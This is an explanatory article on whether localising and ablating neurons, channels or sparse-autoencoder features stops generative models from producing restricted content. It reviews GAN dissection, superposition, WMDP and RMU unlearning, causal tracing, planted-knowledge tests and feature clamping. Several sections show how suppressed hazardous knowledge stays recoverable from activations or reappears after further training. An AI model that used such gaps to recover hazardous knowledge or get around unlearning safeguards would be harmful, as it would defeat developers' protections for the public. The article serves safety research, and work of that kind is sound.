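# Does removing internal units stop generative models from producing restricted content?

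## Units, ablation and restricted content

Generative models are neural networks that produce text, images or other media. They can produce *restricted content*, which is output that developers want to block or the law prohibits, such as hazardous knowledge about weapons, explicit pictures and near-copies of training images. Developers usually deal with this by filtering the model's inputs and outputs, or by training the model to refuse. Researchers also look for the internal parts of the network that respond to a concept, switch them off, and check whether the concept still appears in the output. They call the search *localisation* and the switching-off *ablation*.

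A network's *weights* are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model runs. Its *activations* are the numbers its layers compute for each input.

### An early experiment on an image generator

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, tried ablation on generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and it is trained against a second network that learns to tell its pictures from real photographs. One of their generators produced pictures of conference rooms. The layer they worked on has 512 channels, each a small grid of numbers whose positions roughly correspond to regions of the picture.

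First they enlarged each channel's activation map, kept the areas where the channel was most active, and measured how much these overlapped with the areas that a separate vision model labelled "table", "curtain" and so on. But a channel can be active wherever there is a curtain without helping to produce it, so they also forced sets of channels on and off, and scored each set by how much more of the object appeared with the set on than with it off. There were too many possible sets to try, so they gave every channel a strength between 0 and 1, tuned the strengths by gradient descent with a penalty that favoured small sets, and kept the 20 channels with the highest strengths.

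Switching off the 20 channels for people erased most of the people, and doing the same for curtains and windows erased most of those. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. The effect also depended on the scene. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but removing them from bedrooms was as hard as removing tables and chairs from conference rooms. In some scenes, similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced the windows.

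Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty depends on how optional the generator has learned an object to be. Chairs are close to essential in a conference room, and building codes require windows in bedrooms, so little in the training pictures would teach the generator that either is optional. This is a hypothesis, supported mostly by the comparison between scenes. If it is right, ablation would be harder to use as a safeguard, because success would depend on how closely the content is tied to everything else in the training data, as well as on finding the right units.

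The same paper reports a clearer success with visible flaws. The team took about ten minutes to pick out by hand 20 channels that produced them, then ablated those channels. On images that strongly activated the channels, the Fréchet Inception Distance (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones) fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random channels left it at 43.17. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, later found cases where this kind of repair falls short. In a church generator, the 20 top-ranked channels did not include all the channels causing a texture fault, and the fault remained until the team chose 15 channels for it by hand. Ablating more channels shrank a stain in one picture but also made the trees and the church look worse.

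### What counts as a unit

Most current work concerns transformers and diffusion models, where information takes more routes than in a small GAN.

A transformer that writes text splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Every layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and blocks called MLPs process each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Because each layer adds to a running sum that all later layers can use, ablating one contribution leaves the rest of the sum in place.

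A diffusion model starts from random noise. At each of a series of steps, a denoising network estimates the noise in the current image and the program subtracts some of it, until a clean image remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which the denoising network uses through attention at every step. Each unit in the denoising network therefore acts many times per image. Researchers can ablate units in the text encoder or the denoising network.

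A *unit*, from here on, is any internal part that a researcher can single out and change:

- a neuron, which is a single number in a layer's activations
- a channel, which is a whole grid of such numbers, as in the GAN
- a direction, which is a vector v in the space of a layer's activations; if h is the activation vector and v has length 1, the unit's activity is the dot product h·v
- an attention head
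- a block of weights
- an SAE feature, which needs more explanation and gets it below

None of these is guaranteed to be the right way to divide a given network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats each choice of units as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

### Ways of switching a unit off

Write a(x) for a unit's activity on input x. The common interventions are then:

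| Operation | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | a(x) → 0 | silence the unit |
| Mean ablation | a(x) → (1/n) Σ a(xₖ) | hold the unit at its average over n reference inputs |
| Resample ablation | a(x) → a(x′) | use the unit's activity from some other input x′ |
| Clamping | a(x) → k | hold the unit at a chosen value, which may be negative |
| Weight deletion | w → 0 | set the unit's weights to zero in the stored model |

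Zero-ablating a direction v means subtracting the part of the activation h that lies along it: h → h − (h·v)v. The GAN experiment used zero ablation to delete objects and clamping to add them. Holding 20 door channels at a fixed high value made doors appear on buildings, but not in the sky or on trees, because later layers damped the change there.

The damage from ablation depends heavily on the value that replaces a unit's activation. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) argue in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* that ablation hurts a model both by removing the information the unit supplied and by pushing activations outside the range that later layers normally receive, which acts like added noise. They tested different replacement values on the same random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, a language model that, before ablation, predicted the next token correctly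 60% of the time on their test text. Accuracy fell to about 50% with mean ablation and 48% with zero ablation. It fell to between 18% and 27% with activity resampled from random inputs, depending on the kind of input, so the extra damage came from the replacement values.

A model that fails questions about viruses after an ablation may have lost a unit that carried virology, or its activations may now be somewhat scrambled. This complicates any claim that the ablation blocked something. Telling the two explanations apart requires at least a test of unrelated abilities and a control that ablates random units, such as the 20 random channels Bau and colleagues ablated.

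### More concepts than neurons

In language models, it seems rare for a concept to have a neuron to itself, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. This makes concepts harder to localise. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that very small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to represent five features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out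 like the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere with one another, but features that are rarely present seldom occur together, so the interference causes little error. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces can hold far more features. The paper warns that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

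Superposition makes it hard to ablate one feature without altering others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes three features stored in a plane at 120° to one another. Even if a researcher finds the first direction exactly, subtracting everything along it does more than remove that feature from the plane. The other two features each shrink to about 87% of their length and end up pointing in opposite directions along a single line. Zeroing a neuron is even less precise, because in a layout like the pentagon each neuron carries part of several features.

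A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. In its standard form, it has an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

Here h is the original activation vector, and f is a much longer list of feature activities. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c. The training objective penalises the gap between h and its reconstruction ĥ, and also the total size of f, so that only a few features are active at once. The columns of D form a dictionary of directions, one per feature, and people can often name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

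To change SAE feature j, a researcher replaces its activity fⱼ with a chosen value k. The edited activation is h′ = h + (k − fⱼ)dⱼ, where dⱼ is the feature's column in D. Setting k to zero ablates the feature, and a negative k pushes the activation in the direction opposite to dⱼ. The edit does not change the reconstruction error h − ĥ, the part of the activation that the features don't account for. This error is never zero in practice, as Geiger and colleagues note, and it may also carry some of the restricted content.

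### How researchers score restricted content

The standard test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the experts who wrote it asked about knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to, or is a component of the truly hazardous material. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and a successful intervention should bring a model down to about that level without lowering its scores on other tests. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows.

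To measure explicit imagery, researchers generate images from a fixed list of prompts, run a trained classifier over them, and count the exposed body parts or the images it flags. To measure copying of training images, they use a network to turn each output and the training image into vectors, and count a copy when the vectors' similarity passes a threshold. Mistakes by the classifier or the network carry over into the scores, which cover only the prompts on the list.

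Researchers who ablate hazardous knowledge usually compare their methods with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which was introduced in the WMDP paper. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. RMU retrains a few layers so that text from a *forget set* (examples of what the model should lose) produces activations close to one fixed, large, random vector. A second term in the training objective keeps activations on a *retain set* (examples of what the model should keep) close to the original ones.

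Li and colleagues report that RMU lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But its scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions fell sharply, so the method also removed introductory knowledge it should have kept.

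### Suppressed on the tests, suppressed everywhere, or gone

A score like 31.2% is evidence about how a model answers a particular set of questions. People often want to conclude more than that, and three claims are easy to run together:

1. *Suppression on the tested prompts*: the content doesn't appear in the outputs that somebody checked.
2. *Suppression on all inputs*: no prompt of any kind brings it out.
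3. *Removal*: the information needed to produce it is no longer in the model.

Removing restricted content from a model would suppress it on all inputs, except when the model guesses correctly or the user supplies the content in the prompt. However, suppression on all inputs does not imply that the content has been removed.

Suppose a toy network holds a single fact, which an early layer writes into the activations on every run. One later neuron passes the fact to the output when the prompt is in English, and another does so when the prompt is in French. If a tester who has only English prompts ablates the English neuron, the fact disappears from every test, but a French prompt still produces it. If the tester also ablates the French neuron, no prompt in any language produces the fact. But the early layer still writes it into the activations, where anyone with access to the model's internals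 can read it, and undoing either ablation would return it to the output.

RMU's own evaluation has this problem. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to recover the answers from the unlearned models. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge superficially. Shi and colleagues give an example that should lower confidence in such tests. Two features share one number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A probe that applies ReLU to h and to −h recovers both features, except when both are present at once. It explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when p is 1%. The best linear probe never explains more than half. So a poor linear-probe score doesn't establish that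 a feature is absent.

The example doesn't refute the RMU result, since half the variance is still much more than the probes on RMU found. But RMU changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

Ablation also tests something different from removal. Shi and colleagues separate the claim that a network's activations carry a feature, meaning that some decoder can extract information about it, from the claim that the network's behaviour depends on that feature. Ablation tests dependence. Removal means that no decoder could find the information anywhere in the model, and no list of prompts, however long, can establish that.

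## How units are located, and whether the right ones are found

To ablate a concept, researchers must first choose which units to switch off. Even GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons, far too many to test every combination. Localisation methods instead give each unit a score that takes little computation, and researchers ablate the highest-scoring units. A score can measure how active a unit is on the target material or how strongly the output depends on that unit, and the two measures can select different units.

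### Comparing activity on two sets of text

The simplest method needs a forget set F and a retain set R. The researcher runs the model on both, averages each unit's activity over each set, and subtracts:

sⱼ = (mean of aⱼ on F) − (mean of aⱼ on R)

Every unit whose score exceeds a threshold goes on the list for ablation.

This invented example has four units, and the target is virology. A researcher would see only the numbers. The last column is assumed so that readers can judge the choice of units.

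| Unit | Mean on virology text | Mean on ordinary text | Difference | Ratio | What the unit does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 20 | carries virology |
| B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | handles scientific vocabulary in general |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 9 | carries virology |
| D | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | tracks punctuation |

No threshold selects A and C without B, because B's score lies between theirs. A threshold of 2 selects only A. It misses C, which carries virology information but has low activity, so the model may still answer some of the questions. A threshold of 0.5 selects C but also B, and zeroing B removes an average activity of 2.0 on ordinary text.

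Dividing the two means instead of subtracting them works in this case, since any threshold between 1.5 and 9 selects exactly A and C. But a ratio can also be high for units that are barely active. A unit with means of 0.02 and 0.001 would tie with A. And if B also carried some of the virology, neither score would help, because the researcher would have to either leave that virology in place or damage a unit that ordinary text needs.

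### Measuring influence with gradients

A very active unit may have little effect on the answer. Gradient attribution tries to measure the effect. The researcher picks a number M that summarises the output, such as the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one, and computes how fast M changes as each unit's activity changes. Multiplying this gradient by the activity estimates how much M would fall if the unit went to zero:

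sⱼ = mean over F of aⱼ · ∂M/∂aⱼ

Suppose the gradients in the example are 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B, 3 for C and 0 for D. The scores are then 2.0, 0.6, 2.7 and 0. The quiet unit C has the highest score, and a threshold of 1 selects the two carriers, A and C. One backward pass gives the gradients for all units, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

The estimate assumes that M changes in a straight line, and often it doesn't. Say that M rises with a unit's activity until the activity reaches 1, and is flat after that. At an activity of 4 the gradient is zero, so the unit scores zero, although switching it off would lower M by 1. *Integrated gradients* fix this by averaging the gradient along the whole path from zero to the actual activity:

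sⱼ = aⱼ · ∫₀¹ (∂M/∂aⱼ at activity αaⱼ) dα

For this unit the gradient is 1 over the first quarter of the path and 0 over the rest, so the score is 4 × 1/4 = 1, which is correct.

The same idea works for weights, using the gradient of the model's error on the forget set with respect to each weight. Gradient-based localisation for unlearning has been popular for language and image models, but *SIMU* (2025) cautions that most of the localisation work it surveys includes experiments on models such as BERT, which fill gaps in a text. Little was known yet about how well the methods work on models that write text token by token.

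There is also a shortcut for neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks, which Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, use to edit facts. When such a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity q, to the running sum. Applying the model's final matrix to that vector shows how far the neuron pushes the score of each possible next token. The contribution of neuron i in layer l to token t is:

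c = qᵢ · (W_u W_out)ₜᵢ

where W_out holds the layer's output weights and W_u is the final matrix. For each token of the answer, the team keeps the k neurons with the highest scores. They leave out the last few layers, which have more to do with the model's general command of language. The score covers only a neuron's direct push on the answer, so a neuron that works by influencing later layers can score low and still matter.

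### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is an experiment on the running network, and it has four steps.

1. Run the model on a prompt it completes correctly, and store the activations.
2. Run it again on a corrupted version, for example with noise added to the name the question is about, so that it no longer favours the right answer.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but copy in the stored activation at one place, such as one layer.
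4. Measure how far the right answer comes back.

The score for each place is the share of the lost preference that returns:

R = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

If M is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, then R is 3/4. Repeating this at every layer shows where restoring the activation restores the answer.

A high score shows that information passes through a place in the model, but not that the model stores it there. Bahador (2025), in *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, applied the procedure to a small GPT-2 model trained further on medical abstracts, replacing the right answer with a wrong one as the corruption. For a question about what an abbreviation stands for, patching the final output layer restored 100% of the preference for the right answer, and Bahador concludes that definitions are localised. I don't think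 that follows, because everything a model outputs passes through its last layer, so restoring that layer should restore the answer wherever the knowledge is stored.

### Learned masks and SAE features

The methods so far score units one at a time, so they can miss units that matter only in combination. A *learned mask* handles them together, with the kind of search that Bau and colleagues ran on their GAN. Here each strength mⱼ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the activity of unit j, and gradient descent minimises an objective that is typically something like:

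L_retain(m) − L_forget(m) + λ Σ (1 − mⱼ)

The first two terms are the model's errors on the retain and forget sets. The search is for unit strengths that raise the error on the forget set while keeping the error on the retain set low. The last term adds a penalty for every unit whose strength is reduced, which keeps the set small. Units whose strengths end up near zero are selected for ablation.

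Masks also work on SAE features, but the number of features they select depends partly on the SAE. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used a mask to find the features that encode which country a city is in, in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. They tested whether moving those features from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris would make the model answer "Japan" without changing other facts about Paris. They tried three types of SAE at the same layer, each with about 65,000 features. With the same model and task, the mask selected 12,900 features from one SAE, 2,828 from another and 3,654 from the third.

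Researchers more often select SAE features by how frequently they are active, because most features are silent most of the time. Let φⱼ(S) be the share of tokens in a set S on which feature j has an activity above zero. A typical rule keeps feature j if

φⱼ(F) ≥ α and φⱼ(R) ≤ β

and then ranks the survivors by the difference φⱼ(F) − φⱼ(R). The first condition drops features that rarely respond to the target. The second protects ordinary text, and β involves the same compromise as the threshold in the four-unit example. Raising it admits shared features, and lowering it loses carriers that are occasionally active elsewhere.

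Frequency only describes what a feature responds to. To measure what features do, Hoang and colleagues ablated them one at a time in many different prompts and recorded how the model's scores for the next token changed. They passed the activations through the SAE in both the ablated run and the comparison run, so that reconstruction error would not be mistaken for an effect of the ablation. Few features had a consistent effect across prompts. Features tied to fixed facts were somewhat more consistent than features that support operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, but their effects usually still spread over several directions. So ablating a feature that responds reliably to virology may have one effect in a textbook passage and another in an exam question.

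### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

The obvious way to check a localisation method is to change the units it selects and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out that a successful edit does not establish that the chosen units were necessary, that they were the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the localisation signal is stronger. They compared causal tracing with the success of edits at different layers and found that the tracing gave little guidance about which layer to edit.

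Because a transformer's layers all add to the same running sum, an edit in one layer can override an old answer that came from a different layer. The model then gives the new answer even though the old fact is still stored in the other layer.

The same doubt applies to unlearning. According to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of unlearning is not due to targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. If so, a drop in a model's score after an intervention on "the virology units" is poor evidence that the method identified the right units.

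Pan and colleagues draw the more hopeful lesson that causal tracing is too coarse. They argue that it mostly tracks the subject of a sentence and neglects which fact about that subject is in question. Their example is an edit that changes the next Olympic host city from Tokyo to Los Angeles. After such an edit with ROME, the best-known method based on causal tracing, a model tends to answer "Los Angeles" to other questions about the Olympics too. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME's edits took hold 99.2% of the time and those of the neuron-level method 99.8%, but the neuron-level method had fewer side effects. On one measure, it preserved 84.2% of the answers that should not change, against 37.4% for ROME. On a second measure, the figures were 54.2% and 33.1%.

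That is decent evidence that a more selective edit has fewer side effects. It is weaker evidence about whether the right units were found, because the two methods also calculate the weight changes differently. Side effects alone are also a poor guide. An older neuron-based method in the same comparison left about 80% of those answers unchanged, but its edits succeeded only 18.1% of the time, below the unedited model's 21.5%.

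### Planting knowledge in a known place

Boglioni and colleagues explain why it is circular to treat one attribution method as the reference and score the others against it. This measures whether two methods agree, but nothing independent establishes that either is correct. In the four-unit example, two methods that both reward raw activity on virology text would agree on A and B, and both would be wrong about B. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret without a reference, as when different pruning methods pick different neurons for the same memorised image.

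One way to test whether a method finds the right units is to decide where the knowledge goes before the model learns it. Chang, Thomason and Jia did this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024). They chose a percentage of the neurons in each layer and trained only those neurons' weights until the model reproduced certain passages word for word. They also found that attribution methods identify largely the same neurons for different memorised passages, so ablating those neurons to remove one passage would probably affect others. This account comes from Boglioni and colleagues, who consider the approach a valuable start but note that the training didn't mix in ordinary text and that nobody used the setup to test unlearning.

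They filled both gaps by further training two open language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 fictional people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any. The forget set covered three of the groups and the retain set covered the other three. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models did not memorise the details well enough to be useful.

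The team then ran three unlearning methods. AlphaEdit changes MLP layers in the early and middle part of the network, a choice based on earlier causal tracing work. MemFlex uses gradients to find the modules where the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep diverge, and edits only those. SimNPO does not localise, so it trains against the forget set and may change any weight. For comparison, the team built an "oracle" that is given the true location and applies a very simple unlearning objective there.

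To score localisation, they asked how well the changes to the weights distinguish the forget groups' weights from the rest. The result is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several ways of scoring the changes and gave each method the benefit of its best one. These are the figures for email addresses in the smaller model, where "reproduced" means the share of the answer's tokens that the model still gets right:

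| Method | Forget set reproduced | Retain set reproduced | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

For birth cities, MemFlex brought the score on the forget set down to 0% and kept the retain set at 100%, which would count as a complete success by the usual tests of forgetting and retention. But its localisation score was 0.501, meaning its changes were no better targeted than chance. The model also lost 16 points on a set of hard science questions.

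I think these results count against localisation somewhat less than the table suggests if the aim is to ablate neurons or attention heads. The planted weights are scattered at random through the network, so every layer and every module holds roughly the same share of them, and no choice of layer could have scored above chance. Only a method that picked out individual weights could have done so. The team also checked precision inside the modules that AlphaEdit and MemFlex edit, but found no improvement. They did not run causal tracing on these models. A fairer test for unit-based methods would plant the knowledge in whole neurons and heads. The team tried this in preliminary work and found that the models memorised about equally well, but the models they released use scattered weights. They also concede that ordinary training may not store a memory in any one place.

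The experiment does show that a model can score well on a forget set even when the edits are in the wrong place. It also gives some evidence that the location matters. The team gave every unlearned model the same further training, on fictional people from neither set, and counted how many of 100 forgotten email addresses reappeared. A large share came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after the oracle's edit. For phone and licence numbers, however, SimNPO held up as well as the oracle.

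### What a probe reads and what the model uses

Another way to choose which units to ablate is to pick the features that a probe relies on to read a concept. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those are the features that drive the model's behaviour.

Researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to respond deceptively, and had it answer "True" or "False". They then ranked SAE features in two ways. The first ranking used the size of w·dⱼ, the overlap between the weights w of a linear probe for truth and the feature's direction dⱼ. The second used the average size of the gradient ∂M/∂fⱼ, where M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though this is well above the 0.61 expected by chance. The model was not especially sensitive to the other 88 features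 in the probe's top 100.

The team then ablated features that ranked high on both lists, which changed the model's answer on 13% of statements with 16 features and on 27% with 54. Ablating features found only on the probe's list changed 6% of answers, and ablating random features changed 1%. The probe's output showed the opposite pattern, shifting by 24% when the team ablated the probe-only features and by 5% when they ablated the shared ones. Someone who used the probe to judge success would therefore have preferred the ablation that changed the model's behaviour less. A learned mask that took account of how active the features are, as well as their directions, changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the probe's top features.

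The gap shrinks to 12.2% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only ones when the features come from one half of the statements and the ablation is tested on the other. The result also comes from one model and one task, and even the strongest of these ablations left 73% of the answers unchanged. The ablation did not make the model more truthful either. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False". But the warning still applies to restricted content, because a probe for virology may lead a researcher to features that accompany the subject while the model uses other features to answer.

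### If most neurons have one job

Localisation would be easier if neurons didn't mix unrelated concepts, as the superposition account implies they do. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who helped establish that account, attacked it in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The newsletter thezvi quotes the essay at length. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

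His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper he co-wrote presented it as a clear example of mixing. He now thinks it detects a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. He proposes that neurons in language models grow offshoots during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The inputs that activate it look arbitrary unless one knows how it developed.

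In 2023 Cammarata, then at OpenAI, could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The network is the same, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both. thezvi warns that the 1.7% and the 90% are not directly comparable.

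Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said that several of the essay's examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning. Hindustan Times also reports a worry that even if researchers can understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could take part in something dangerous when active together with a neuron for socks.

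Whether a neuron has one job depends largely on how broad a description can be and still count as one job. Cammarata is willing to treat a neuron's two or three meanings as belonging together within the network. That may be right as an account of how networks learn, but it changes less for ablation than one might hope. Head Topics reports that a 30 October revision of the essay says the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have a V shape in common. Ablating it to stop a model recognising cats would also interfere with recognising cars, whatever the neuron is called.

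If Cammarata is right even on a strict reading, and nearly every neuron has one narrow job, ablating a neuron would do less damage to unrelated abilities. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes the larger hope that, with much better interpretability, developers could simply deactivate the undesirable parts of a model. But several neurons could still do the same job. Cammarata's own view suggests that each subject involves many neurons, since he holds that bigger models learn narrower ones and expects a concept like deception to break up into finer parts, as virology presumably would too.

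If 50 neurons each carry a separate piece of a hazardous subject, and a method has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it will find all 50 only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰) and will miss two or three on average. Backup components would make the real odds worse, because they become important only after something else has failed, and a method that scores units in the intact model can overlook them. Nanda's example raises a separate difficulty. If a hazardous ability lies in a combination of neurons that each have a legitimate function, a method could identify every function correctly, and a developer still could not ablate any of the neurons without impairing a legitimate function.

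Goodfire has promised a technical companion paper that will report what percentages of neurons have only one function. Those percentages will matter for interpretability in general, but a developer who wants to use ablation as a safeguard also needs to know how many neurons share each function.

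## Ablating features and neurons in language models

Most recent experiments on switching off hazardous knowledge in language models edit SAE features. They use nearly the same procedure but differ in which features they edit, when, and by how much.

### Clamping SAE features

Take an SAE trained on the activations of one layer, and a set S of features that a researcher has chosen to suppress. The intervention repeats these steps at every token:

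1. Run the model up to that layer and take the activation h.
2. Encode it to get the list of feature activities f.
3. Decode f to get ĥ, and keep the reconstruction error ε = h − ĥ.
4. Wherever a feature j in S is active (fⱼ > 0), replace fⱼ with a fixed value k. Call the edited list f′.
5. Decode the edited list and add the error back: h′ = Df′ + c + ε.
6. Hand h′ to the next layer and continue the run.

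Everything that the edit doesn't touch cancels out, which leaves the single-feature edit from before, summed over the active features in S:

h′ = h + Σ (k − fⱼ)dⱼ

Without step 5's error term, the model would run on the SAE's approximation of its activations, which harms performance before anyone edits a feature. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) measured this on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small chat model, in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. This substitution raised the model's loss on ordinary web text by 0.886, which means the probability it gave to the correct next token fell to about 41% of its former value, on geometric average. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) also saw scores fall on material they wanted to keep before they removed any features, in *Neuralyzing the Trace*.

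### Why zero was not enough

Farrell and colleagues made an early attempt to unlearn hazardous knowledge this way, using WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and two models, Gemma-2-2B-IT and its predecessor Gemma-2B-IT. The older model answered 44.0% of the questions correctly, but some of those answers would have been lucky guesses, so the team kept only the 172 questions it got right under all 24 orderings of the four options. This filter is imperfect, because on 39 of the 172 the model still picked the right option in every ordering when the question was removed from the prompt.

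A case study examined feature 9163, in the ninth of Gemma-2B-IT's 18 layers, which responds to text about evolution, mutation and adaptation. The test question asked why it matters that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. The model initially assigned more than 99% probability to the correct answer, A. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and values down to −5 had very little. Between −10 and −15, probability began to shift from A to C, an incorrect answer. At around −18 to −20, C had more than 99%. Scores on unrelated MMLU questions did not drop at any value down to −30.

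The feature's activity peaked at 10.88 on the WMDP text, so a clamp at −20 moves the activation at least 2.8 times as far as ablation does. Such a large change was probably necessary because the feature was only one of several sources of the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A leads C by 9 points in the model's scores, and that each unit of the feature's activity contributes 0.3 points of that lead. If the activity is 10, zeroing the feature removes 3 points, and A still wins by 6. Clamping it to −20 removes 9 points and brings the two options level, because the feature now contributes 6 points against A, cancelling the 6 from the other sources. On this account, a negative clamp offsets the contribution of the rest of the network but removes no more information than zeroing does.

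The model's wrong answers fit this account. A model that had lost the fact should guess, without consistently favouring one answer. This model switched to C with near certainty and got 19 of the 24 orderings wrong. For other features and questions, that number ranged from 2 to 24. Farrell and colleagues distinguish destroying knowledge from exchanging it for something else, and say it isn't clear which is easier or more desirable.

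The paper supports the often-repeated claim that zeroing is ineffective and negative values are necessary, but only with evidence from this one feature and question. The team's tests with many features at once started at −1.

For those tests they selected features by how often each was active, excluding any active on more than about 1% of ordinary text. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, clamping the top 10 features harmed the model's predictions on web text less than clamping 20 or 50. At a similar level of forgetting, clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, although it seemed to add less loss on web text. The paper's summary, that side effects were similar to or larger than RMU's, therefore fits the MMLU results better than the web text results.

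### Deciding when to intervene

In a clamp, the SAE's encoder determines where the edit happens and the decoder determines its direction. Arditi and Chughtai suggested in 2024 that RMU works partly by detecting hazardous prompts and then adding a large vector that overwrites the model's activations. Farrell and colleagues tested whether their clamps worked the same way by keeping the biology features as triggers but pushing activations along the directions of randomly chosen features. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, this made forgetting much weaker and added more loss on web text, so the original directions mattered. In Gemma-2B-IT, the random directions worked just as well, so the SAE may have served mainly to detect when to disrupt the activations.

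Triggering the clamp on any activity above zero is crude because it changes weak activations by nearly as many units as much stronger ones. With the clamp value k set to −20, a token with an activity of 10 shifts by 30 units, and a token with an activity of 0.1 shifts by 20.1. A passing mention of adaptation is therefore changed about two-thirds as much as a passage on viral evolution.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, made the trigger less sensitive. They report that features were rarely exactly zero, although SAE training is meant to keep most features inactive. Their first method, Clamp Prime, acts only when a selected feature exceeds a small positive threshold. Their second, Refusal Clamp, monitors ten biology features without editing them. If any exceeds 0.05, it sets a separate feature, whose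 automatic label relates to refusal, to −500.

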